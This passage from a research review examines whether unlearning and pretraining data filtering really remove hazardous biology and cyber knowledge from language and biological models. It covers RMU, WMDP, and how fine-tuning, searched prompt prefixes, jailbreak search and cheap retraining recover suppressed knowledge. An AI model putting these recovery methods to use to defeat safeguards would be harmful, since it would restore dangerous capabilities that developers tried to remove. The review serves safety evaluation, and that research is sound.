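Here μ is a part that everyone shares, eᵢ is a part specific to person i, and α sets how much people have in common. This α is unrelated to the one in Wolf and colleagues' theorem. The answers for the new people all come from one subset of the vocabulary, so early in fine-tuning, every new fact pushes the model towards that subset. Because the people in set A share μ with the new people, the training pushes the model's representations of the people in set A in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α.

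The effect is like sliding a map sideways under a fixed grid, which makes every town's grid reference wrong but leaves the distances between towns unchanged. At the worst point of the collapse, the simplified model still ranked the right answer first for most people in set A when limited to answers from A's part of the vocabulary. Palit and colleagues restored almost all recall of set A by cancelling the shared shift. In a pretrained language model, they restored old facts by removing a single direction from each update to the weights.

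Each new fact also moves individual old facts in slightly different directions. These small movements add up, and cancelling the shared shift doesn't reverse them. They caused the slow decline at the end, which is the part that Palit and colleagues count as real loss. This loss was greatest in Set B, because its answers overlapped with the new ones. When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, the model steadily lost facts from both sets, with no sudden collapse.

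Fine-tuning hides memories when it moves them together and erases them when it moves them apart. Refusal training looks more like moving them together because it pushes many different requests towards the same few stock phrases, but these experiments tested only facts about people. To erase dangerous knowledge, a developer would have to deliberately cause the slower, fact-by-fact damage without harming anything the model should still know.

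## Experiments on unlearning dangerous knowledge

Unlearning is a deliberate attempt to damage a model's knowledge of particular facts. The best-known methods did badly when other researchers tested them in 2024. In one test, ten examples of ordinary biology restored about 90% of the points a model had lost on questions about dangerous biology. Newer methods have done much better, though mostly in their developers' own tests. The method closest in design to real removal costs nearly as much as training a new model.

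### Training a model to forget

The simplest way to unlearn is *gradient ascent*, which adjusts the weights to make predictions on the forget set worse instead of better. On its own, this soon damages everything else the model can do, because the same weights serve many purposes. Developers therefore combine it with ordinary training on the retain set, so that the whole process minimises

−(error on the forget set) + λ × (error on the retain set)

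where λ (lambda) sets how much weight the developer gives to keeping other abilities.

Choosing settings like λ is hard. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the training error can keep moving steadily in one direction while the balance between forgetting and retention first improves and then gets worse. They needed up to seven rounds of tuning to find good settings for one case, and about six more when they changed the model or the data. A method can therefore look poor because of bad tuning, or look good only on the model its developers tuned it for.

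Researchers usually judge unlearning with two tests. Ideally, the model's score falls to the level of guessing on the material it should have lost and stays the same on a test of general ability.

### The WMDP benchmark

Most of this research uses the test from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) test consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. Specialists wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. An early version had 4,157 questions, and the conference version has 3,668.

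A public quiz on how to build weapons would itself be dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge that precedes, is related to or forms part of the hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues discarded questions that experts considered too sensitive, then used 122 discarded biology questions to check whether the public ones were a good stand-in. Before and after unlearning, a model scored about the same on the discarded questions as on the public ones. A fall in the public score therefore seems to indicate a similar fall on more dangerous questions, at least when they are in the same format.

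"The WMDP Benchmark" attempts unlearning only for biology and computer security. The researchers left chemistry out of the unlearning experiments because they weren't sure that the safety benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general ability.

### How RMU works

The same paper introduced *Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (RMU), which became the standard method for comparison. RMU doesn't train the model's answers directly. It trains the internal activity that produces them, in four steps:

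1. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and picks one fairly early layer to work on.
2. They choose a random direction for the activity at that layer and keep it the same throughout training.
3. When the model reads text from the forget set, such as biology papers or passages about hacking, training pushes its activity towards a large vector in the random direction.
4. When the model reads text from the retain set, which consists of Wikipedia articles, training holds its activity close to that of the frozen copy.

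In symbols, the training minimises the sum of two terms, each averaged over the tokens of the text:

‖h − c·u‖² on forget text + w × ‖h − h₀‖² on retain text

Here h is the activity of the model being trained, h₀ is the activity of the frozen copy, u is the random direction, c sets the size of the push, and w sets how strongly to protect everything else. Later layers then receive noise instead of information about dangerous biology, and the model typically answers hazardous questions with gibberish. Training needs to change the weights in only three layers.

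Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and MT-Bench rates the quality of a model's conversation from 1 to 10. All the other figures are percentages.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
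| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Earlier methods did far worse. LLMU, for example, lowered Zephyr's biology score only to 59.5%, while cutting its MMLU score to 44.7% and its MT-Bench score to 1.00, the lowest possible.

However, the MMLU averages hide some damage. RMU also removed introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, the two MMLU subjects closest to the unlearned material. If all 57 subjects counted equally, a loss of 30 points in each of these two would lower the average by only about one point.

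Li and colleagues also looked for signs that the knowledge was still there. Linear probes did only slightly better than guessing. They then ran an automated search for jailbreaks on two questions, using an earlier version of the method. The search succeeded on the original Yi model in under 50 steps but still produced gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. But Li and colleagues acknowledged that wrong answers can't show whether a model has fully lost the knowledge. They were mainly thinking of models on a company's own servers, where the company could apply unlearning after any customer's fine-tuning and just before deploying the model. They did not claim to have solved the problem of someone retraining an open-weight model.

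### Recovery from ten ordinary examples

A few months later, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the published RMU version of Zephyr much harder. They compared it with two models they had trained themselves. One used *negative preference optimisation* (NPO), a more stable relative of gradient ascent. The other used DPO for ordinary refusal training on the same dangerous subjects.

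They fine-tuned each model on ten examples from a retain set of general biology, which by design didn't overlap with the hazardous material.

| Protection | WMDP biology | After ten examples | MMLU before the ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | – | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 49.7% |

RMU had lowered the biology score by 34.5 points, and fine-tuning on ten passages of general biology restored 31.7 of them. Ten such passages can't teach a model the answers to more than a thousand questions about dangerous biology, so the answers must still have been in the weights. The fine-tuning changed the models' MMLU scores by less than two points. With a thousand passages of the same kind, all three models recovered completely.

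By this measure, RMU was easier to undo than refusal training, even though refusal training isn't claimed to remove knowledge. NPO was the hardest of the three to undo, and Łucki and colleagues saw signs that it had changed the model more deeply, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by about six points.

Łucki and colleagues then tested whether a prompt could bring the knowledge back without retraining. Adding a piece of text before each question raised the RMU model's score from 29.9% to 53.9%, and the NPO model's from 29.5% to 46.0%. They had developed the text using only six questions, but it worked across the whole benchmark, so the answers couldn't have been in the prompt. This directly supports the elicitation reading of the argument's opening premise, in a model whose developers had tried to remove the knowledge. It also shows that a failed attack proves little, because they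 found the text with a modified version of the automated search that had failed against Li and colleagues' model.

However, the researchers had full access to the models' weights while they searched, which someone using a company's chatbot wouldn't have. The recovery was also less useful than the score suggests, because although the added text let the RMU model hold a conversation about the hazardous questions again, its written answers were often wrong and overconfident.

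In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) had already found a likely reason why RMU was so easy to reverse. An RMU model adds roughly the same large burst of noise to its internal activity whenever it reads something hazardous. Cancelling that noise restored about 71% of the lost score in biology and 45% in computer security. They took the incomplete recovery as a sign that RMU also did some deeper unlearning. But when Łucki and colleagues cancelled the change separately at each layer, the biology score returned to 64.7%, slightly above its level before unlearning, so RMU seems to have erased very little, at least in biology. In a comment on Arditi and Chughtai's post, one of RMU's developers was no longer sure whether to call it unlearning or a robust form of refusal.

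### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Retraining a model to test whether unlearning worked can teach it the knowledge the test is meant to detect. Łucki and colleagues addressed this by retraining on very few examples, drawn from other subjects. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to retrain a model on much more of the forgotten material without teaching it the answers to the test.

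They start with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a second world where it was founded in 1949, and where developers trained a model on that world's documents and then had it unlearn the date. If unlearning really removes the date, nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from. In the language of information theory, the *mutual information* between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero:

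I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and Y is the correct answer. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can train models in parallel worlds, so Deeb and Roger approximate the definition with an experiment. As an analogy, suppose someone claims to have forgotten a hundred phone numbers, but after being shown eighty of them, recites the other twenty. The numbers are unrelated, so the person can't have worked out the twenty from the eighty. They must have remembered the twenty all along, and seeing the eighty somehow helped them recall the rest.

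The experiment does the same with a model, usually Llama 3 8B:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century, and divide them at random into five groups of 157.
2. Make the model unlearn all five groups.
3. Retrain it on four of the groups.
4. Test it on the fifth, which it hasn't seen since the unlearning.

The unlearning suppressed all five groups of facts in the same way, so retraining the model on four of them can undo the suppression of the fifth. But this retraining can't teach the model the facts in the fifth group. If the model now gets those facts right, they must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

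Retraining might also raise the model's score just by giving it practice with the style of question. Deeb and Roger therefore retrained the original model in the same way and divided the unlearned model's score by the original's to get what they call the recovery rate. They tested gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on the material it should keep by no more than 5%.

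That figure slightly exaggerates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 65% on questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%. A recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores about 57%, which is four-fifths of the way from 25% to 65%. Most of the information had still clearly survived.

The same experiments suggest that tests on invented facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is. Such tests are common in this field because researchers can control exactly what the model has seen. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on made-up birthdays and then had it unlearn them. Their results suggest that facts learned through fine-tuning are easier to unlearn than facts from pretraining, which is where dangerous knowledge normally comes from.

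A high recovery rate is strong evidence that unlearning failed, but a low one is weaker evidence that it worked, because a different kind of retraining might recover the knowledge.

### Attempts to make unlearning last

If retraining undoes unlearning, one response is to train the model to resist retraining. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their method simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

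Independent tests were less encouraging. According to Łucki and colleagues, the method stops some fine-tuning attacks but has no effect on others. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested this defence and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that small changes to the retraining, sometimes just a different random seed, could defeat a protection that had looked durable. They concluded that such defences are very easy to overestimate, and that developers should claim protection only against the attacks they have tested.

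Even if a defence made a model hard to retrain, the model might still hold all the dangerous knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that tests based on how quickly knowledge returns are unreliable for such models, since slow recovery normally counts as a sign that the knowledge has gone.

Another approach is *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used an unlearned model as the teacher and started the student from random weights rather than the teacher's. The teacher may still contain dangerous knowledge that no longer appears in its outputs, but the student learns only from those outputs, so it acquires the teacher's useful abilities without the hidden ones.

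Lee and colleagues also showed why ordinary fine-tuning can't achieve the same thing. They fine-tuned a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material, which is the best possible example to copy. The fine-tuned model's unwanted abilities still came back easily with further training. How easily such abilities return therefore depends mostly on the weights the training starts from, even when two models give nearly the same answers.

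Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried partly randomising a copy of the unlearned model's weights, then training that copy to imitate the unlearned model. More randomisation makes the unlearning harder to reverse, but repairing the model then takes more compute. At the strongest setting, the model resisted retraining as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% as much compute. This result comes from small models and simple language and arithmetic tasks, though the method also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

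Needing that much compute removes much of the reason for unlearning, which is supposed to take much less compute than retraining. Distillation still has one practical advantage over filtering, since the developer had to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data instead of finding nearly every dangerous document. But if the teacher model still reveals some of the dangerous knowledge in its answers, the student could learn it.

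### Unlearning in 2026

More recent work has tried to get similar robustness with only as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated why retraining works so quickly. A model's internal activity varies from one text to the next, and most of the variation lies along a few *dominant components*, directions that many texts share. The small remainder lies along many *minor components*, which carry more of what is specific to each text.

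Standard unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and retraining changes them back. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of a change that retraining reverses is roughly

1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where σ² is how much the activity varies along that component, T is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant. Suppose retraining has reversed 95% of the change along a dominant component. Along a component with a hundredth of the variation, it will have reversed only 3%. This fits the forgetting experiments on invented people, where fine-tuning hid facts by moving them together and erased them by moving them apart.

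Xiao and colleagues therefore designed *Minor Component Unlearning* (MCU), which excludes the dominant components and concentrates the unlearning on the rest. It can be added to other methods. The best combination included *MLP Breaking* and *CIR*. MLP Breaking makes the output of certain parts of the network on forget text as different from the original as possible. CIR, an earlier technique, removes the dominant components from each weight update.

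They tested the combinations on Llama 3.1 8B using Deeb and Roger's design, so the scores after retraining are for facts the model hadn't seen since unlearning. The arrows show the change from before to after retraining. Each MMLU score is for the unlearned model before retraining.

| Method | Biology | MMLU | Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | 65.1% | 57.6% | 65.1% |
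| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8% | 45.5% | 28.7 → 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 → 58.8% | 58.7% | 27.3 → 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 → 29.7% | 64.8% | 20.2 → 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 → 26.4% | 64.5% | 25.9 → 31.6% | 64.7% |

With the best combination, a model retrained on four-fifths of the forgotten biology facts still scored close to chance on the rest. The unlearning had lowered its MMLU score by less than one point. No result from 2024 came close. This is also evidence against the claim that suppression strong enough to matter must ruin the model, at least as far as MMLU can measure.

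Most of the improvement in biology came from CIR, which lowered the score after retraining from 58.8% to 29.7%. MCU lowered it another 3.3 points, but that may be partly luck, since chance alone can easily move a score by three or four points on a test of about 157 questions, the size Deeb and Roger used. MCU made a larger difference in computer security, lowering the score after retraining from 37.2% to 31.6%. The results changed little across most of the settings tested for how many components MCU ignores. The exception was in biology, when MCU ignored only two components instead of eight. Retraining then raised the score from 20.3% to 36.7%, which is worse than without MCU.

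In the biology test, RMU lowered this model's MMLU score by almost 20 points, compared with one or two points for the models in Li and colleagues' experiments. Yang and colleagues warn about this sort of variation between models. This general damage may explain some of RMU's incomplete recovery in biology.

There are good reasons not to treat the problem as solved. Xiao and colleagues focused on retraining and left for later work both jailbreaks and the possibility that compressing a model could restore the removed knowledge. They also ran the tests themselves, and both RMU and tamper-resistant training looked considerably stronger before outsiders tried to break them.

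In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) report similar durability for a method that removes toxic language. They trained a small detector to recognise toxic text from a model's internal activity, while training the model to prevent the detector from succeeding. They report that the toxic language stayed away after retraining and after the kinds of attack that Łucki and colleagues had used on RMU. But they tested only small models, with at most two billion parameters, and producing toxic language takes no specialised knowledge, so it's unclear whether the method would erase a large body of scientific facts.

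In the July 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues divide unlearning into three levels. At the lowest, the model stops showing the knowledge. At the next, the knowledge is weaker inside the model. At the highest, which they call true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one trained without the data to be forgotten. None of the methods they review reach the highest level, and they argue that the two lower levels are not a meaningful defence when the knowledge is hazardous.

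That standard seems too strict. A model could differ from a retrained one in many harmless ways, and a safeguard that fails against someone who has the weights could still stop most people who can only send prompts. The survey is more convincing on the narrower point that the usual benchmarks, including WMDP, are good at showing that a model has stopped displaying knowledge but can't prove that the knowledge is gone.

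Of the methods so far, distillation has the strongest case for removing knowledge, because a student that starts from random weights has no old knowledge to recover. MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU has the best results among methods that need less compute, but it edits a model that once held the knowledge, so the only evidence of removal is that attacks have failed to recover it.

### What a multiple-choice score leaves out

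Nearly all of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. Researchers normally read the answer from the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D, without asking it to write anything. This is a useful test of removal because it can detect knowledge in a model that would refuse or write gibberish. But because the model writes nothing, a recovered score doesn't show that it can give useful help. The recovered RMU model, for example, gave confident wrong answers.

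A low score is ambiguous too, because a model can score 25% whether the knowledge is hidden or missing. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, criticises the use of answers to held-out questions as sufficient evidence that editing a model's weights has removed the knowledge.

Knowing facts is also different from being able to use them. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the necessary steps. Skills are harder to test, particularly with a design like Deeb and Roger's, because practising a skill on some problems usually helps with others. Deeb and Roger therefore removed the questions that tested skills from their version of WMDP, which Xiao and colleagues also used. This omission probably matters little for biology, where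 many of the dangers depend on specialised facts. In computer security, much of the danger lies in skills like reading unfamiliar code and finding its flaws, so a model could forget every fact in the test and still be good at hacking.

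## Experiments on leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Data filtering is the strongest case for removal, because a prompt can't draw out what a model never learned. In experiments published since 2025, filtered models were harder to retrain than models made to unlearn the knowledge after training, and they revealed little of it when prompts supplied no new facts. But the same models could use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them, and an attacker with the weights and the right data can undo the filtering for less than $100. The largest model in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, so the results are only indirect evidence about the most capable models.

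### What filtered models don't know

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same design and differed in how much text about dangerous biology the researchers had filtered out. The full filter has two stages:

1. A program checks each document against a list of technical terms that are common in writing about dangerous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data.
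2. A small classifier, which has learned to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology, scores the other documents and rejects those above a threshold.

The word list flags about 8% of documents, and only those go to the slower classifier. The whole process adds less than 1% to the computation used in training. A cruder version skips the classifier and discards every flagged document.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on biology questions from WMDP. Someone who knows no biology can score 46% on the original questions by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped those that other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also ran a *cloze* test, which hides the options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. Guessing scores about 25% on both tests.

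| Filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added for the last phase of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The general average combines MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading. None of the three filters lowered it by more than about half a point, and two raised it.

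Filtering lowered the models' scores on the cloze test to about the level of guessing. On multiple choice, it removed only 42–50% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of the remaining lead may come from test-taking tricks, ordinary biology knowledge that rules out some wrong options, or documents the filter missed.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got a slightly smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data. A medium-sized model's score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat guessing. They found no significant loss on any of their tests of harmless abilities.

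The same study found that it's hard to judge a filter before training a model on the filtered data. A large model following written instructions was the best classifier on artificial test documents. But when Chen and colleagues used it as a second check on real documents, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

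### Retraining a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on text related to biological threats, and the models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The best methods applied after training held up less than a tenth as long, and retraining can usually undo them in a few hundred steps or fewer.

Retraining on unrelated text gave an even clearer contrast. Equally long retraining on Wikipedia articles didn't improve the filtered models' answers about dangerous biology at all. Retraining on the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a protection that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, so the answers must still have been in the weights, as with RMU.

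Rathi and Radford (2026) found a smaller advantage in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, then retrained them on medical text. Undoing their most thorough filter took 13 times as much text as undoing the unlearning method RMU, but undoing ordinary document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. Rathi and Radford measured how well the models predicted medical text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, which may explain part of the difference.

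Even 10,000 steps isn't much protection in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can retrain a model for 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the longest attack would cost about 50 dollars in computing.

An attacker may find it harder to get the text than the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of more than 24,000 documents that specialists had assembled as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. They think a comparable collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert help, and that a truly dangerous one might be even harder to build. They note that nobody knows how good the collection would have to be for the attack to work.

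O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the protection by training models on false information about biological threats, but this didn't clearly help. The false documents often raised the models' scores, perhaps because they made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. The researchers conclude that planting false beliefs this way is difficult at scale.

### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

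O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the models through the prompt. In two of these attacks, the prompt didn't contain the answers. One showed the model 16 other questions with their correct answers, and the other added text that an automated search had found. Filtering made the models more resistant to both, particularly on the cloze test.

A third test did supply the answers. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for someone who had read the summary. When the prompt included the summary, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

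Filtering is a good answer to the claim that any model can be prompted to do anything, if the claim means that the right prompt can draw dangerous knowledge out of any model. Prompts that didn't contain the filtered facts recovered little. But filtering doesn't protect against prompts that supply those facts, because the filtered models could still read them, and no developer would want to remove that ability.

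It is less clear how much this helps an attacker, since anyone who had the summary could have answered the question without a model. A user who has the right papers but lacks the skill to use them is more worrying. These questions don't test whether a model can help such a user, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model would probably be bad at it. A more capable model could do much more with the same papers.

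The test also gave the model the right passage, so it didn't measure whether a model with a search tool could find that passage itself. Facts scattered across many papers should be harder to recover by searching than facts that are easy to find online.

A developer can partly close this gap by adding another safeguard. When O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models mostly failed to answer questions about dangerous biology even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and put the answer in the prompt. Combining filtering with circuit breaking is therefore more promising for a model on a company's own servers than for one whose weights anyone can download.

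Filtering may also help such a company less directly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a filtered model connected to a database of the missing facts, and giving everyone else the same model without the database. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the facts will have to reason about them at length in its chain of thought, which gives the company's monitoring software much more text in which to spot a dangerous request.

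### Text the filter misses

A filter has to find almost all the relevant text, including text in documents about other subjects. GPT-2, for example, was trained on English documents, some of which contained a few words of French. Rathi and Radford recall that people could still prompt it to write basic French.

They therefore filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. A small classifier marks the medical words and phrases in each document. Training then either skips the marked tokens when it adjusts the weights, or skips them and also hides them from the model. They use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and aim to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology.

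Rathi and Radford measured the effect by calculating how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. After the stronger form of token filtering, their largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth as much computing. After document filtering, it did as well as one trained with about one-thirtieth as much. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance.

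These results depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added a few labelling errors, the filter became much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, since a large enough model can learn most harmless subjects from what is left. But this makes the model somewhat worse at everything.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

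Knowledge localization is another way to cope with poor labels. For each passage, the training algorithm computes a *gradient*, which shows how to change every weight to reduce the model's error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block some of these changes so that what the model learns about a chosen subject goes mainly into a reserved part of the network, which the developer later deletes.

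*Beyond Data Filtering* describes a stricter version, which blocks the changes at the weights themselves instead of in the network's internal activity. It handles text differently depending on its label:

| Label | Weights the model uses to predict the text | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | All | Reserved only |
| Safe | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
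| None | All | All |

Practising on safe text without the reserved weights prepares the rest of the network to work after the deletion.

The method can still work when some virology text is unlabelled, even though unlabelled text can change any weight. Once the reserved weights have learned some virology from labelled passages, they also help the model predict virology in unlabelled ones. The model then makes fewer errors on those passages, which leaves less for the other weights to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single position in the network's internal activity. Afterwards, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also closely tied to that position.

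*Beyond Data Filtering* measures how much knowledge remains after deletion. The researchers trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its Spanish, but left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. This share fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

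They then removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it by retraining took seven times as long as it did after RMU. Strict filtering was equally hard to undo, but it also discarded every article on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The routing method kept those articles and needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

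When Cloud and colleagues tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters, deleting the reserved part also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary web text. Brief retraining repaired most of the damage. After they then retrained the model on two documents about hazardous biology, it was still clearly worse than before at predicting other hazardous text, but only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

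Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) have since tried a related method on models with up to 5 billion parameters. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, they gave an 800-million-parameter model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Each module can be on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on its data, and the remaining model resisted retraining about as well as a filtered model did. When half the training data had no labels, their method removed the chosen knowledge much better than filtering did.

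However, they removed labels at random, so the experiments don't show what happens when labelling errors follow a pattern. The documents that slip past a real filter probably have something in common, such as unusual wording, so the modules might absorb them less well. The tests also measured how well the models predict text, not what they can do with their knowledge. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company hasn't used the method in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

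### Biological models trained without certain viruses

Some developers already release models trained without dangerous data. Some of these models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations or design new molecules. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs. Its training data excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

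ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks involving the viruses excluded from its training data. When testers tried to get it to produce viral proteins, the developers described the results as "effectively random".

*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether fine-tuning would restore the missing ability. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, reports in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that it partially did. But Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. The test therefore shows that fine-tuning improved the model, but not how much of the lost ability came back.

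Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same protein model, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. Retraining on the excluded proteins restored almost all the lost performance. Larger models needed more computing to retrain, and the largest needed three to six times as much as the one with 650 million parameters, but retraining it still cost only $47–79.

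The filter also worked unevenly. The researchers could be confident that filtering had made the largest model worse at predicting the effects of mutations for only one family of viruses, the retroviruses. A model's average score on excluded material can therefore fall substantially while its performance on part of that material hardly changes.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* gives a more pessimistic assessment of current filters for models of DNA. It reports that retraining can quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases, for instance when the model has to generalise from one species to others in the same genus. Some useful information about the excluded viruses may even be present before retraining, since linear probes could extract it from the models' internal activity.

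GovAI concludes that leaving out data slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them, at least when the data is public and anyone can download the model. It notes that retraining a model has historically taken time and skill. Coding agents could reduce both, which would make the low computing cost of retraining matter more.

### Working out what is missing

Several of these studies report that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, meaning that filtered models fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size. But the filtered models still improve as they grow. In the tests by Maiwald and colleagues, scores for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest unfiltered models and by 0.071 between the smallest and largest filtered models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Roland and colleagues found the same pattern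 in language models. These results are less reassuring than they sound, because what an attacker can do depends on the model's actual ability.

Scaling up improved the filtered protein models about 36% as much as it improved the unfiltered ones, although the true figure could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. Some of this gain may come from general rules about proteins that also apply to viruses. Some may come from non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, which this version of the filter left in the training data.

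*ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests for DNA models, found that AIDO.DNA-7B was highly competitive at classifying viruses and their hosts, although its training data contained no viral sequences. The researchers suggest that it learned from fragments of old viruses that have become part of the DNA of other organisms. If so, the training data still contained some of the missing information in another form. Sorting viruses into groups may also need little understanding, since a standard program that only looks for similar sequences beat some of the models on certain tasks.

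There is less evidence on whether language models can infer filtered facts. The models in the filtering experiments are probably too weak to infer much, and the 2026 studies used models no larger than those of O'Brien and colleagues. Moonshot's Kimi model has more than 400 times as many parameters as theirs. Companies could run these experiments at full scale, but Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that they are "incredibly secretive" about training. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for an open-weight model, but O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer had published precise details of what it removed or how well this worked.

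Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in larger models. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a few that it finds with a search tool. If that happened, filtering would work better as models grew to a certain size and then start to fail, and developers could not predict the failure by extrapolating from small models.

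### Facts and skills

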